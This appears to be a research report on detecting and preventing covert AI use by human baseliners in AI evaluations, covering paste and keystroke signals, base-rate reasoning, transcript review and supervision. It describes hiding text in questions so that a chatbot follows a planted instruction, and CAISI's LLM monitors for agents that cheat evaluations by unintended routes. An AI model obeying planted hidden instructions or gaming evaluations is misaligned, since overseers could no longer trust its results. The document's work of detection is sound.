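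The JetBrains logs suggest that the number of pastes is a weak signal of AI use. Between October 2022 and October 2024, external pastes rose by about one per month among developers who had adopted JetBrains' AI assistant, and by 0.4 per month among those who had never used it. The second group may have included people who used ChatGPT in a browser. Returns to the editor from another window rose by 6.4 per month in the first group and fell by 7.6 in the second. These small trends across hundreds of people do not help in judging whether one person used AI during a single afternoon.

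The amount of pasted text may be more informative. *Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews* (Fowles, Falor and colleagues, 2026) compared keystroke logs from an introductory programming course before and after it began to allow AI. Pasted text made up a larger share of what students entered after AI was allowed. The course also changed its teaching and grading that year, so AI may not explain the whole increase.

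### What makes a paste suspicious

*From Idea to Classroom in Days* (2026) lists several warning signs in student programming logs, including sudden growth in the code from pasting, few edits before a correct solution, code written straight through from start to finish, and unusually regular timing. Each is understandably suspicious, but it is hard to find out how often honest professionals produce the same patterns.

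*Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?* (Davalos and Zhang, 2026) provides some of the best data. It uses editor snapshots taken every 15 to 45 seconds during short programming tasks in which people could accept AI code completions or copy code from a chatbot. The 45 people with enough data for a comparison added 188 characters in intervals containing AI code, compared with 51 in their other intervals.

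They also examined 1,331 keystroke records from a 2019 programming course, before students had access to language models. Only 0.2% contained an insertion of more than 100 characters. But those students were beginners, and a professional who pastes a configuration file would easily exceed 100 characters.

Davalos and Zhang simulated 150 programming records of people pasting in a complete AI solution and lightly editing it, because no public dataset contained any. A classifier separated these almost perfectly from real work and mistook only one of 219 real records for wholesale pasting. They acknowledge that this is partly because they built the simulated records around large pastes. The classifier was poor at telling people who had used some AI from people who had used none, with an F1 score of 0.590 for the unassisted group. A human baseline that forbids AI depends on this distinction, though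 it hardly matters in a classroom that allows AI.

The results also show that people who use AI often rework its code, so heavy editing of a pasted function doesn't establish that a baseliner worked without AI. Only 13.7% of accepted code completions survived intact to the end of the task. Participants discarded 81.1% of the code they had copied from the chatbot and never kept a copied piece intact. People who used AI deleted relatively more than people who didn't. Newer models write code that needs less repair, so the pattern could be different now.

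These findings suggest four things to check about a large paste.

| Feature | What would raise suspicion | Innocent explanation | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | One block contains most of the final script | The baseliner wrote it in another editor | Davalos and Zhang tested size on real AI use in short tasks and on simulated wholesale pasting, but not on expert baselines |
| Origin | The text is not in the task files, permitted documentation or the baseliner's earlier work | It came from the baseliner's private notes or old code | Xu and Malkin used outside origin in surveys, without ground truth; its value for expert code is inference |
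| Timing | The baseliner copies the instructions, leaves, and returns with a solution | The baseliner was drafting elsewhere | Shen and Tamkin saw programmers copy instructions and paste back code; nobody has measured how often honest experts do something similar |
| Later correction | The code works at once and hardly changes | The baseliner tested it before pasting | Davalos and Zhang tested this only in simulation, and real AI users made many changes |

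The size and source of pasted text seem more useful together than separately. A 60-line block that solves the task and has no known source needs an explanation, but a block of the same length that matches the documentation is harmless, as is an unfamiliar line of eight words.

*Online46*, a study of memory and thinking in British people born in 1946, combined two signals in this way to identify participants who may have written down digits they were supposed to memorize. The researchers flagged only people in the top 10% both for time spent outside the test page and for accuracy. If the two measures are unrelated among honest people, about 1% would meet both conditions by chance. In expert work they may well be related, because someone who reads more documentation could also do better.

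Researchers can also set thresholds using people known to have used AI. For their business-writing task, Cruces and colleagues set the cut-off at a jump of 75 words within a minute because three-quarters of the people who used the built-in assistant had a larger jump. The rule would therefore miss the remaining quarter. A baseline study could do something similar by asking a few baseliners to complete some tasks openly with AI and comparing the logs.

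### Typing rhythm

None of these checks detects someone who reads a solution on a phone and types it out. Xu and Malkin doubt that survey participants would bother, because retyping an answer takes about as long as writing one. That reasoning fails for expert work. An expert presumably spends most of the 56 minutes for munge_data working out the conversion rules and getting the code to run, while retyping a finished script might take five or ten minutes.

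Researchers have tried to use keystroke timing to detect when someone is copying text rather than composing it. People who compose text pause before words and sentences and go back to revise, whereas people who copy text tend to type straight through. Crossley and colleagues collected 4,992 essays from Mechanical Turk workers before ChatGPT existed, chose 500 good ones and had workers retype them. A model trained on the keystroke logs distinguished composed from retyped essays with 99% accuracy. This was an easy case, because the retypists had a complete text in front of them and no reason to disguise what they were doing.

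Kundu, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Keystroke Dynamics Against Academic Dishonesty in the Age of LLMs*, got much weaker results. They had 40 students answer questions first without help and then with AI tools, and added two older datasets in which people either composed or retyped text. Their detection model was 82% accurate when it had been trained on other typing by the same person. For people who were not in its training data, accuracy fell to between 64% and 67%, and it wrongly flagged about 40% of the genuine writing. Collecting typing samples from each baseliner in advance would help, but even with such samples the model wrongly flagged about 26% of the genuine writing.

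Neither study tested programming. Editors complete names and brackets automatically, and programmers jump between files and retype commands from documentation, so a model trained on essays could easily misclassify their typing. Bucknell University reports that Rajesh Kumar, one of Kundu's co-authors, is beginning to study AI-assisted programming with his students. Kumar cautions that keystroke analysis isn't ready to decide misconduct cases by itself. The Duolingo English Test, an online language exam, uses it in a more limited role. *Keystroke Analysis in Digital Test Security* (Niu, Shih and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system looks for signs of copy-typing and passes them to human proctors.

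A participant using AI could also imitate natural pauses. Davalos and Zhang's classifier still caught 82.5% of simulated cases in which the person pasted an AI answer in chunks, but they concede that retyping the answer at a natural pace would defeat any method based only on timing.

### Prolific's authenticity check

Researchers who recruit through Prolific can use the company's detector. In *Authenticity checks*, Gordon (2026) describes a check for LLM use that examines more than 15 behaviors, including pasting and tab switching, while participants answer free-text questions, but doesn't analyze the words themselves. Gordon, who works for Prolific, reports a precision of 98.7% (the share of flags that were correct) and a false-positive rate of 0.6%. Neither figure measures the share of AI-written answers that the check catches.

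Both figures come from Prolific's internal testing. The company also has a separate check for bots. In one of its studies, the check correctly classified all 125 surveys completed by AI agents and all 124 completed by people. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* cites no outside replication of that result. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who studies AI in surveys, told the site that nobody can verify the study's claims because Prolific hasn't given external researchers access to the checker.

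Even if the published accuracy of Prolific's LLM check is right, it doesn't apply to most expert baselines. Prolific's *What are authenticity checks?* advises against using the check when a task involves outside research, tools outside the study or very short answers. Someone solving the munge_data task needs a terminal and will probably look things up. The check is better suited to a question such as "Explain how you would approach this problem", asked on its own page.

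Prolific doesn't treat a flag as conclusive either. In an earlier help page, *What is an authenticity check?*, it tells researchers to review the flagged answer and consider the participant's explanation before rejecting it. It also tells participants that a flag is a signal for the researcher to review.

### How often a flag is right

The chance that a flagged run was really assisted depends on three quantities: the share of all runs that are assisted (*p*), the share of assisted runs that the method flags (*d*), and the false-positive rate (*f*). Among flagged runs, the assisted share is

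*d* × *p* / (*d* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)).

Suppose a method flags 80% of assisted runs and 5% of unassisted ones. These rates are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for expert baselines. If 8% of 1,000 runs are assisted, the method flags 64 of the 80 assisted runs and 46 of the 920 unassisted ones, so 58% of its flags are correct. If 30% are assisted, it flags 240 assisted runs and 35 unassisted ones, so 87% of its flags are correct. The share is lower in the first case because there are fewer assisted runs to catch and more unassisted runs to flag by mistake.

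At the 6% rate METR's reviewers observed in their trial with experienced developers, about half the flags would be wrong. Kundu and colleagues' better result for unfamiliar typists corresponds to catching about 61% of assisted writing and wrongly flagging 40% of genuine writing. If 8% of the writing were assisted, only 12% of those flags would be right, hardly better than the 8% expected from choosing at random.

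When assistance is rare, reducing false positives raises the share of correct flags more than catching extra cheats does. In the example with 8% assisted, raising the detection rate from 80% to 100% would make 63% of flags correct. Cutting the false-positive rate from 5% to 1% would make 87% correct.

The formula also shows why Prolific's 98.7% precision may not hold in another study. If that figure and the 0.6% false-positive rate come from the same test, roughly 30% or more of the answers must have been AI-written. In a study where 8% were AI-written, precision could still be high, but at most about 94%, even if the check caught every AI-written answer.

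Long tasks also make false flags more likely, because a method that examines every paste has many chances to make a mistake. If an honest baseliner pastes 50 times during a run and each paste has an independent 1% chance of triggering a flag, the chance of at least one flag is about 39%. A false-positive rate that looks low when measured on single survey answers can therefore be far too high for an eight-hour run.

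A second signal can make a flag much stronger. If 8% of runs are assisted and two independent signals each have the 80% detection rate and 5% false-positive rate, 96% of runs that show both signals would be assisted. But signals from the same log are rarely independent. An honest baseliner who pastes a long example from the documentation has also left the window to copy it, so recording that they left adds almost no evidence beyond the paste itself. Evidence from outside the log, such as a screen recording that shows where the text came from, would add much more.

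## Reading transcripts, recordings and answers

Reviewers need to watch the screen recording, which can show where a pasted block came from, and read the transcript, which records the run's commands, their output, the edits to each file and any notes. They then have to judge whether someone with the baseliner's background could plausibly have produced the work unassisted. The accuracy of such judgments on expert runs is unknown, so the signs below are best treated as reasons to look closer.

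Before examining a baseliner's work, a sensible reviewer solves the task, or studies a reference solution, and lists the facts that anyone would have to discover to solve it. On munge_data, those would be the conversion rules, some of which might appear in only one example file. The reviewer then looks for when the baseliner could have learned each fact. Other people's runs on the same task and the same person's runs on other tasks help to establish what is normal.

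### Signs in a transcript

Some transcripts contain a complete solution with no exploration or errors. Experts usually print a file, try something, get an error message and try again. METR's baseliners spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of things, so a run in which the first script works without revision is unusual. It is less unusual on a short task, since many programmers can write ten correct lines. On a longer task, the baseliner may have recently solved the same problem at work, or drafted and tested the script in an editor on their own laptop. They may also have found a published solution, which could break the rules without involving AI.

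A script can also reflect knowledge that has no visible source in the transcript. If it uses an obscure function option and the baseliner never opened a help page, they may have remembered the option or read the documentation in a browser that the server can't see. But nobody could remember facts that exist only in the task's own files. If a script correctly handles a quirk of an example file that the baseliner never displayed, they must have looked at the file somewhere else or guessed. That still doesn't show that a model was involved, because the baseliner could have downloaded the file to read it more comfortably.

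Chatbots often add explanations that the person writing the code wouldn't need. They put "Load the input file" above a line that obviously does that, number the steps, and write a paragraph describing a function that will run once. A contractor hoping for a speed bonus has little reason to do any of this. However, some people comment this way because their employer requires it or because they teach, and others write the comments first as an outline and fill in the code afterwards. The edit history can confirm the outline explanation by showing that the comments are older than the code. A script without such comments is no more trustworthy, because a cheat can delete them in seconds.

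A change of style halfway through a script may mean that two authors wrote it. For example, the first 40 lines might use one-letter variable names, while the next function uses long descriptive names and declares a type for every input. But the baseliner could have reused a function from an old project, or a formatting program could have tidied part of the file. In written notes, a sudden switch to fluent English may come from a translator, which some studies permit. Judging style requires a sample that the person definitely wrote alone, and a work sample from a recent job application may not qualify.

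Apparent leftovers from copied text are more telling. A placeholder file path such as "/path/to/your/data", or an answer to a question nobody asked, suggests that the text was written for someone else. Documentation also contains placeholder paths, so the reviewer should check whether the passage came from there before drawing a conclusion.

A reviewer could also have several models solve the task and compare their scripts with the baseliner's. Similar structure would be weak evidence of AI use, since people and models are likely to solve a standard problem in much the same way. A shared unnecessary check or odd variable name would be stronger evidence, unless it came from a well-known example in the documentation.

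These signs of AI use often share an innocent cause. A programmer trained under a strict style guide will write explanatory comments, long names and type declarations, so a reviewer who counts each as separate evidence will become far too confident that the programmer used AI.

### One session, two readings

The following session is invented. A contractor works on munge_data over a terminal connection, and nobody has recorded the contractor's screen.

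| Minutes | What happens in the terminal |
|---|---|
| 0–3 | The contractor prints the instructions and all six pairs of example files |
| 3–14 | No input |
| 14–21 | The contractor types a 45-line script from top to bottom, correcting two typing mistakes. It calls `json_normalize`, a function for flattening nested JSON, with three optional settings. One comment reads "Step 2: flatten the orders into one row each" |
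| 21 | The script gives the right output for five examples and fails on the sixth, which contains an empty date |
| 21–24 | No input |
| 24–26 | The contractor changes one line, all six examples pass, and the contractor submits |

An honest contractor could easily have produced this. In that case, they spent 11 minutes comparing the examples and planning the conversion in steps, which they then wrote as comments. They knew the function's settings by heart because they flatten nested JSON every week, and they typed steadily because they had finished thinking. They overlooked the empty date because it occurs in only one file, and they needed three minutes to find the problem. They finished faster than the 56-minute rating because this is their specialty.

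A contractor using a chatbot could also have produced it. They would have copied the printed examples from the terminal window, exchanged a few messages with the chatbot, and typed out its script from the other half of the screen. That script would have included the comment but not handled the empty date. The contractor would then have given the chatbot the error message and had a one-line correction three minutes later.

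Every row is consistent with both assisted and unassisted work. People and models both overlook empty fields, so the failed test is weak evidence that the person worked alone. Suppose that 60% of assisted runs and 30% of unassisted runs look roughly like this. The transcript then doubles the odds of assistance, which would raise an initial 8% chance to about 15%, enough to justify a closer look but not an accusation.

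A screen recording of minutes 3 to 14 could settle whether the contractor used AI if it showed a chatbot, or the contractor scrolling between examples and making notes. A motionless screen would be inconclusive, because the contractor could have been thinking or using a phone. The contractor's earlier scripts might also help. If they too are full of numbered steps and calls to `json_normalize`, those features are much weaker evidence of AI use.

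### Experienced developers on video

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* describes what reviewers saw in recordings of experts who had agreed to work without AI on some tasks. The trial measured how AI affects completion time, so the recordings served mainly to check compliance and show how people spent their time.

METR recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and METR paid them $150 an hour. Each developer listed work that the project needed, such as fixing bugs or adding features, split into tasks of up to about two hours. They predicted how long each task would take with and without AI. METR then decided whether the developer could use AI on each task, using a simulated coin flip for nearly all of them. The developers completed 136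 tasks with AI allowed and 110 with it forbidden.

Where AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Where it was forbidden, they couldn't use generative AI, including code completion based on a language model. They could still use search engines, which sometimes use AI themselves, so the rule didn't exclude every AI-written answer.

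The main analysis fits this equation to the 246 tasks:

log *T* = α + β × AI + δ × log *F* + ε

*T* is the working time the developer reported, including any changes after another developer reviewed the code. AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, *F* is the developer's earlier prediction of the time needed without AI, and ε is the remaining variation. Including *F* adjusts for the coin flips having happened to put slightly harder tasks in the AI group. The raw averages differ by 34%, but after the adjustment, tasks took 19% longer with AI. The speed ratio *r*, completion time with AI divided by completion time without it, was about 1.19.

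The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists and machine learning experts were further off, predicting reductions of 39% and 38%. A baseliner who admits to using AI and says it saved five minutes may be similarly mistaken, so researchers shouldn't use that estimate to correct the recorded time.

METR attributes the slowdown partly to the setting. The developers knew their projects extremely well, while the AI tools performed poorly on codebases averaging over a million lines and often produced code that the developers rejected. Baseline tasks are usually smaller and less familiar, and the models of late 2026 are much stronger, so the 19% slowdown is a poor guide to how hidden assistance affects a baseline today.

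To find out how the developers worked, METR paid programmers who knew Cursor to label 128 screen recordings. The recordings totaled 143 hours, 29% of all the time developers spent. The labelers noted, at a resolution of about ten seconds, whether the developer was reading code, running tests, writing a prompt and so on. METR checked one in ten of their submissions and offered a $250 bonus for accurate timing.

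The three of 54 recordings that showed forbidden AI use came from this labeled set. At least one case looked accidental. Some developers had tried to prevent such accidents by switching to VSCode, which is nearly identical to Cursor but lacks its AI features, whenever AI was not allowed.

With so few recordings, the 95% confidence interval around the 6% rate runs from about 1% to 15%. The true rate among the study's participants was probably higher than 6%. METR had dropped another developer for widespread cheating in that developer's first batch of tasks and excluded their work from all results. The labelers also started with the shortest recordings, in which developers had less time to be tempted, and developers often didn't record small changes after a code review.

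The labelers' instructions focused on how developers spent their time, not on catching rule-breakers. Their note-taking tool apparently played videos at five times normal speed by default, which would shorten a ten-second look at a chatbot to two seconds. A team that uses recordings to verify a baseline should probably slow the video around sudden improvements in the code.

METR used the recordings to check the developers' self-reported times as well as their compliance. On the recorded tasks, it found a slowdown of 24% from the self-reported times and 25% from the length of the videos, so the result didn't come from relying on self-reported times.

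### Ten security professionals

Offensive cybersecurity is harder to review, because someone who goes straight to the answer may be relying on expertise, memory or help. In 2026, Lyptus Research, an AI safety group, used METR's method to estimate time horizons for hacking tasks. The best-performing models it tested succeeded half the time on tasks that take human experts a little over three hours.

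The project grew out of a smaller study by Sean Peters. Peters (2025) acknowledges in *Extending Cyber Task Horizons* that the human times in the smaller study "leaned heavily on AI assistance rather than professional baselines." The tasks' difficulty ratings therefore came partly from AI. Peters and a colleague, Jack Payne, planned to use professional estimates in the extended version.

The later study covers 291 tasks, which Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, describes as having completion transcripts and time estimates calibrated by ten offensive cybersecurity professionals. A calibrated estimate may be only an expert's judgment rather than the duration of a timed run. In that case there is no run to review, though the expert could still have asked a chatbot for the estimate. Miller (2026), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Cybersecurity Tasks*, a conference talk by a collaborator,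 however, refers to human participants attempting tasks of increasing length.

Clark and Miller don't mention any check for AI use, and neither does The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. All three accounts are brief and would probably have left out such a detail, so they don't show whether Lyptus checked.

Three of the five benchmarks in Peters's first study were capture-the-flag competitions, in which players break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. Players often publish walkthroughs afterwards. A professional who goes straight to the weakness may have recognized the type of flaw, remembered that particular puzzle, read a walkthrough or asked a model. The commands could be identical in all four cases, so a reviewer of these transcripts might not be able to tell which one occurred, a problem that munge_data doesn't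 pose.

### What a written answer gives away

Some baselines consist of written answers, with no commands or code edits to examine. Researchers then have to rely mostly on the text, and they are usually tempted to look for passages that resemble a chatbot's output.

For *AlienBench*, Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen (2026) asked 100 people on Prolific to describe a creature from another planet and told them not to use AI or web search. They scored each description by how many of ten features, such as movement or reproduction, differed in kind from those of Earth animals. They excluded two suspicious responses because of markdown (symbols that mark headings and emphasis) and unusual subheadings. They acknowledge that they couldn't detect subtler AI use from the text.

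That filter catches people who paste a chatbot's reply without cleaning it up. It misses anyone who asks for a plain paragraph, removes the symbols or retypes the reply. It also misses people who take only the idea, for instance a creature that rolls instead of walking, and describe it in their own words. In this benchmark the idea earns the points, so a participant could get most of the benefit of AI without leaving a trace in the style.

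Formatting would be an even worse filter for experts. Programmers write markdown every day in documentation and bug reports, and many would use it in an answer box out of habit.

Hidden AI assistance probably doesn't change AlienBench's main finding. The participants averaged 1.93 out of 10, while the ten models' averages on the same prompt ranged from 2.16 to 6.88, with a mean of about 4.1. If ten of the 100 participants had submitted typical model text, the other 90 would have averaged about 1.7, and the gap between people and models would be wider than reported. But the participants were crowd workers and the benchmark rewards long descriptions, so the gap is weak evidence about what people can imagine when they try hard.

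A text classifier can examine more than formatting. Veselovsky and colleagues could train theirs on human summaries written before ChatGPT existed, but no such collection exists for a new expert baseline. Its designers would need to gather answers that similar experts wrote under supervision, along with AI answers from current models, and repeat some of this work whenever the models changed. Many technical answers, such as a number or a file name, are also too short to have a style that a classifier could detect.

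Human raters also need known examples, which Xu and Malkin lacked when they inspected survey answers by hand. A better procedure would mix answers of known origin with the others without telling the raters which they were. The raters' error rates on those answers would give some idea of how far to trust their other judgments, provided that a person had edited some of the known AI answers to sound natural.

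### Questions that separate people from models

Researchers can also add questions that people and models tend to answer differently. *Just Be Human* (Dgani, Geva and Goldstein, 2026) used 11 questions from research on cognitive biases, which are ways human judgment systematically departs from logic or probability. One question mentions a randomly drawn number, 65, and then asks what percentage of the countries in the United Nations are African. Another asks how many different two-person committees can be formed from ten people.

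Answers can look human without being wrong. Dgani and colleagues trained a standard classifier on the pattern of answers from 914 Prolific participants, 12 language models and an AI system that Sean Westwood had designed to pass as a survey participant. In each test, they used a model or system that they had left out of the training data. The average AUC was 0.993. AUC is the chance that the classifier rates a randomly chosen AI response as more AI-like than a randomly chosen human one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC for Westwood's system was 0.983, and the average stayed at 0.993 when they used only the three most informative questions.

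This is impressive evidence that the classifier can detect surveys an AI has filled in from start to finish, but expert baselines usually face a different problem. A contractor could answer all 11 questions honestly and then use a chatbot for munge_data, and the classifier would correctly label the survey answers as human. The classifier might also wrongly flag experts, since a mathematician will calculate that there are 45 possible committees, as a model presumably would, while many other people guess. It would need testing on people from the relevant profession before anyone used it on them.

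### Hidden text

The ICML organizers hid instructions in PDFs and caught reviewers who had used AI. Researchers can do the same on a web page, for example with white text on a white background. A participant who copies the whole question into a chatbot also copies the hidden text. If the answer then contains an unusual word requested in the hidden text, the researcher has strong evidence that the participant gave the question to a model.

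This trick suits surveys built around long passages. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 960 Americans on Prolific using short stories about a fictional chatbot called Waso. In one, a person cooking for a friend with a nut allergy asks Waso for recipes. A participant who wanted a model's opinion of the risks would have to give it the story, most easily by copying the text.

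An answer containing the word is strong evidence of AI use because honest people have almost no way to produce it by accident. An answer without the word is much weaker evidence that the participant worked unaided. Photographs, ordinary screenshots and rephrased questions don't carry the invisible text. The model may also ignore the instruction or warn the user about it, and the participant may notice the strange word and delete it. Screen readers, which blind people use to listen to web pages, can read hidden text aloud, so an honest participant might follow the instruction, thinking it was part of the task.

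Hidden text is awkward to use in a terminal task because programmers print and search files in ways that reveal hidden characters. In munge_data, extra text in the example files would also change the data that the baseliner has to convert. The researchers could instead put the hidden text in the web page with the instructions, but they would have to remove it before giving the same instructions to the AI models under test, because it could affect the models' results. Someone who asks a chatbot only about an error message would never trigger it.

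### Letting a model read the transcript first

Reading every transcript closely takes a lot of expert time. Evaluators of AI agents have the same problem because agent transcripts can be very long, and some now use language models to search them for cheating. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates AI systems, explains in *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* how it built such a tool.

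CAISI began with reviewing models that flagged too much, such as every internet search an agent made. Staff checked the flagged passages, kept their verdicts for later testing and gradually narrowed the rules. The models had to cite the numbered message containing the problem so that a person could find it quickly. CAISI ran several models on each transcript, used their disagreements to find unclear rules, and combined their scores. It also gave the models the intended solution, the agent's result (success or failure), and examples of what should and shouldn't count. The intended solutions made a large difference in cybersecurity challenges, where models had wrongly flagged legitimate approaches. Clearer task rules also reduced false alarms.

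CAISI has since contributed to a joint paper on these methods with the UK AI Security Institute and other evaluators. According to CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, the paper includes case studies that use Inspect Scout, an open-source tool for analyzing transcripts.

Much of this procedure could apply to human runs. The software would number and time each command and edit, and the reviewing models would receive the rules, the reference solution and the result of the run. They would also need a few unassisted runs by other experts as a reference for how much exploration is normal. A deliberately oversensitive first pass might flag every large block of code that appears without earlier attempts and every fact without a visible source. People would then check those moments in the screen recording, which is much quicker than watching all of it.

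An agent's transcript includes its online searches, but if a baseliner asks a chatbot on a phone, the transcript shows only the effects on their work. Comparing runs with a reference solution is also less useful here, because CAISI did this to find agents that had reached the goal by an unintended route, and a baseliner with a chatbot may well submit the intended solution. A model reviewing human runs would therefore have weaker evidence than CAISI's reviewers had, and its success on agents is no reason to expect similar accuracy.

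Testing whether a reviewer can detect AI use would require runs of known origin. Some experts would work under close supervision without AI. Others would use AI in specified ways, from requesting a full solution to asking two questions about error messages, and some of them would try to hide it. The test should also include people who ask a model for realistic mistakes and dead ends to type in, since a determined cheat could do this. The researchers would have to keep some people and tasks out of the design process, or the reviewer might learn one person's habits or one task's usual solution. They should report the detection rate separately for each kind of help, because an average could hide a complete failure to detect small requests for help.

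Estimating the false-positive rate would be the expensive part. Even if the reviewer flagged none of the unassisted runs, the researchers would need 59 such runs to be 95% confident that the rate was below 5%, and 299 to be equally confident that it was below 1%. At the $150 an hour that METR paid its developers, one-hour tasks would cost about $9,000 or $45,000 in wages, before supervision. Eight-hour tasks would cost eight times as much.

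## Supervision, blocked access and incentives

Detecting hidden AI assistance after a run is expensive and unreliable, so researchers have good reason to prevent it. Measures range from asking participants not to use AI to supervising them in a room with filtered internet access.

| Measure | Route to AI it closes | Routes it leaves open | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request or pledge | Use by people who didn't know the rule | All of them, for someone willing to lie | May suggest that cheating is common |
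| Paste restrictions | Quick transfer of text to and from a chatbot | Screenshots, phones, retyping | Unrealistic for programming; removes the paste record |
| Monitored remote session | Chatbots on the screen under observation | Phones and computers out of view | Exposes private files and the baseliner's home; some experts will refuse |
| Study-issued computer | AI assistants in the baseliner's usual software | The baseliner's other devices | Delivery and setup; unfamiliar tools may slow people down |
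| Network blocking | Known AI websites and AI search summaries | Phones on mobile data; AI tools that the filter misses | Can block useful pages |
| Supervised room | Phones and other people, during the session | Evenings and unsupervised breaks | Travel, fixed hours and a small local pool of experts |

### Requests and pledges

Asking participants not to use AI takes little effort and can prevent breaches that come from unclear rules. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) recommends telling participants that AI tools are prohibited and asking them to confirm that their answers will be their own. It also suggests inviting anyone confused by the instructions to contact the researchers instead of consulting outside tools. That would be useful in a baseline, where confusing instructions give participants an obvious reason to open a chatbot.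 The paper warns that such statements may suggest that AI use is widespread, which could discourage participants who care about a fair study.

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) relied heavily on participants' promises not to use external tools. Prolific workers answered multiple-choice questions in math, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with a chatbot supplied by the study. Their solo answers are a human baseline, though not an expert one. Participants had to make the promise repeatedly, and the instructions warned that breaking it could affect their pay. The page also prevented them from copying the question text.

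Chang and colleagues wanted to add a bonus of $0.10 per correct answer to the $5 they paid for the whole task, but worried that this would encourage cheating. They therefore compared a pilot of 100 people without the bonus with a pilot of 60 people with it. Accuracy was only about 3 percentage points higher with the bonus, which they attributed to slightly greater effort. This is reasonable evidence that the bonus didn't cause widespread cheating, but the comparison can't detect cheating that was equally common in both pilots.

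The low scores are more reassuring. In the main study, people working alone got 41% of the high-school math questions right, while GPT-4o got 85%. Even if every honest answer had been a random guess among the four options, only about 27% of the answers could have come from a chatbot as accurate as GPT-4o. The real share was presumably much lower, because honest people do better than chance.

Xu and Malkin asked 50 people not to use AI and required them to agree to this. The paste rules flagged none of them, compared with 8% of the people who weren't asked. The difference was not statistically significant, so the pledge may have helped or the result may be due to chance.

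### A prevention experiment from 2023

*Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* describes a larger test in July 2023. The researchers randomly assigned 720 Prolific workers to nine versions of a task to summarize a medical abstract. The versions combined three forms of request with three levels of difficulty in using a chatbot.

One set of instructions asked only for high quality. Another made an indirect request, asking workers to summarize the abstract "in your own words". The third told them directly not to use ChatGPT or other AI models and warned that the researchers would be monitoring for it. Within each group, some workers could copy the abstract normally, some saw it as an image, and some had copying and pasting disabled. A classifier trained on human and AI summaries then estimated how much AI each group had used:

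| Request | No obstacle | Abstract shown as an image | Copy and paste disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

The direct request alone lowered the estimate by 3.6 percentage points and disabling paste alone by 3.5, but with about 80 people in each group, chance could easily explain differences of that size. Together, the two measures lowered it by almost 12 points. Across all the groups, the indirect request had no clear effect. Since the direct version combined a request with a warning about monitoring, the experiment can't separate their effects.

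The direct request may also have made the summaries worse. Among summaries the classifier labeled as human, those written under the direct request kept fewer of the abstract's key terms. The request may have reduced effort. But AI summaries kept more of these terms, so the difference could also have arisen because the classifier missed more AI text in the other groups.

These rates are now mainly of historical interest. In July 2023, showing text as an image made it harder for many people to use a chatbot, but current chatbots easily read screenshots. The finding most likely to still hold is that a substantial minority of workers ignored an explicit ban on AI even when using it was less convenient.

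### Blocking copy and paste

Some recent studies have added further restrictions. The negotiation experiment in *ChatGPT, what am I missing?* disabled copying, cutting, pasting, dragging text and the right-click menu on its task screens. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) asked participants in a writing study to use full-screen mode, checked that they had read the AI policy, and blocked pasting into the text box for the group without AI. The paper acknowledges that someone could still use AI on another device and type the story with convincing pauses.

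Full-screen mode hides other windows, which may prevent an absent-minded visit to a chatbot. Paste restrictions can interfere with honest work. Someone writing the munge_data script would normally move code between files and paste error messages into a search engine. If pasting were blocked, the recorded completion time would partly measure the effect of the restriction.

Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) decided against blocking paste in the image-captioning experiment in *When an AI Judges Your Work* because a visible obstacle might prompt people to look for ways around it. For expert programming, blocking paste would make the task less realistic, which seems reason enough to leave it enabled and log each paste.

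### Supervising people who work from home

A remote supervisor can watch a shared screen live, or researchers can record it for later review. A live supervisor can stop an accidental breach, such as when a code editor starts suggesting whole functions. But live supervision takes an hour of staff time for every hour of the run, unless one person watches several screens.

Neither method shows the baseliner's desk. A second camera behind the chair could show a phone, but it would also show the baseliner's home and perhaps their family. Recording a personal computer also raises a privacy problem, because private messages or an employer's confidential code may appear on the screen.

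Lending the baseliner a computer solves much of that second problem, since the computer contains nothing private. Researchers can remove AI assistants, turn off AI code completion and stop the baseliner from installing other software. They can also route the computer's internet traffic through a filter that blocks chatbots and AI search summaries. However, the baseliner has to work without their usual shortcuts and settings, which could add minutes to a short task. A practice session on a different task would reduce the delay.

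A filter can either block listed sites or permit only listed sites. The first kind leaves new or obscure AI tools accessible. The second is much stricter, but researchers have to predict which documentation an expert will need, and they will sometimes be wrong. With either kind, a baseliner at home can still use a phone on mobile data, and preventing that requires someone in the room.

### The Active Site trial

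*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes what is probably the strictest published attempt to keep a group away from AI. Active Site, a research organization in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the trial between June and August 2025 to test whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience, so this was a novice uplift study, not an expert baseline.

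Participants came to the laboratory five days a week for 39 four-hour sessions. They attempted tasks such as growing cells and assembling DNA, without instruction from staff. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use AI and the internet, and 76 to a control group that could use the internet but not AI.

All participants worked on laptops and phones that the study provided. For the control group, filters on the devices and the network blocked all known AI tools, including the AI summaries in search engines. The study also blocked email and messaging apps, and participants could read online forums but not post questions. The two groups worked in separate spaces. Monitoring software recorded which applications and websites they used and for how long.

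These measures covered the sessions, but participants went home every day for eight weeks. The rules barred them from studying the tasks outside the laboratory and barred the control group from using AI for help. The laptops and network filters could not enforce either rule at home. Someone who was stuck could have asked a chatbot in the evening and returned with a plan the next morning.

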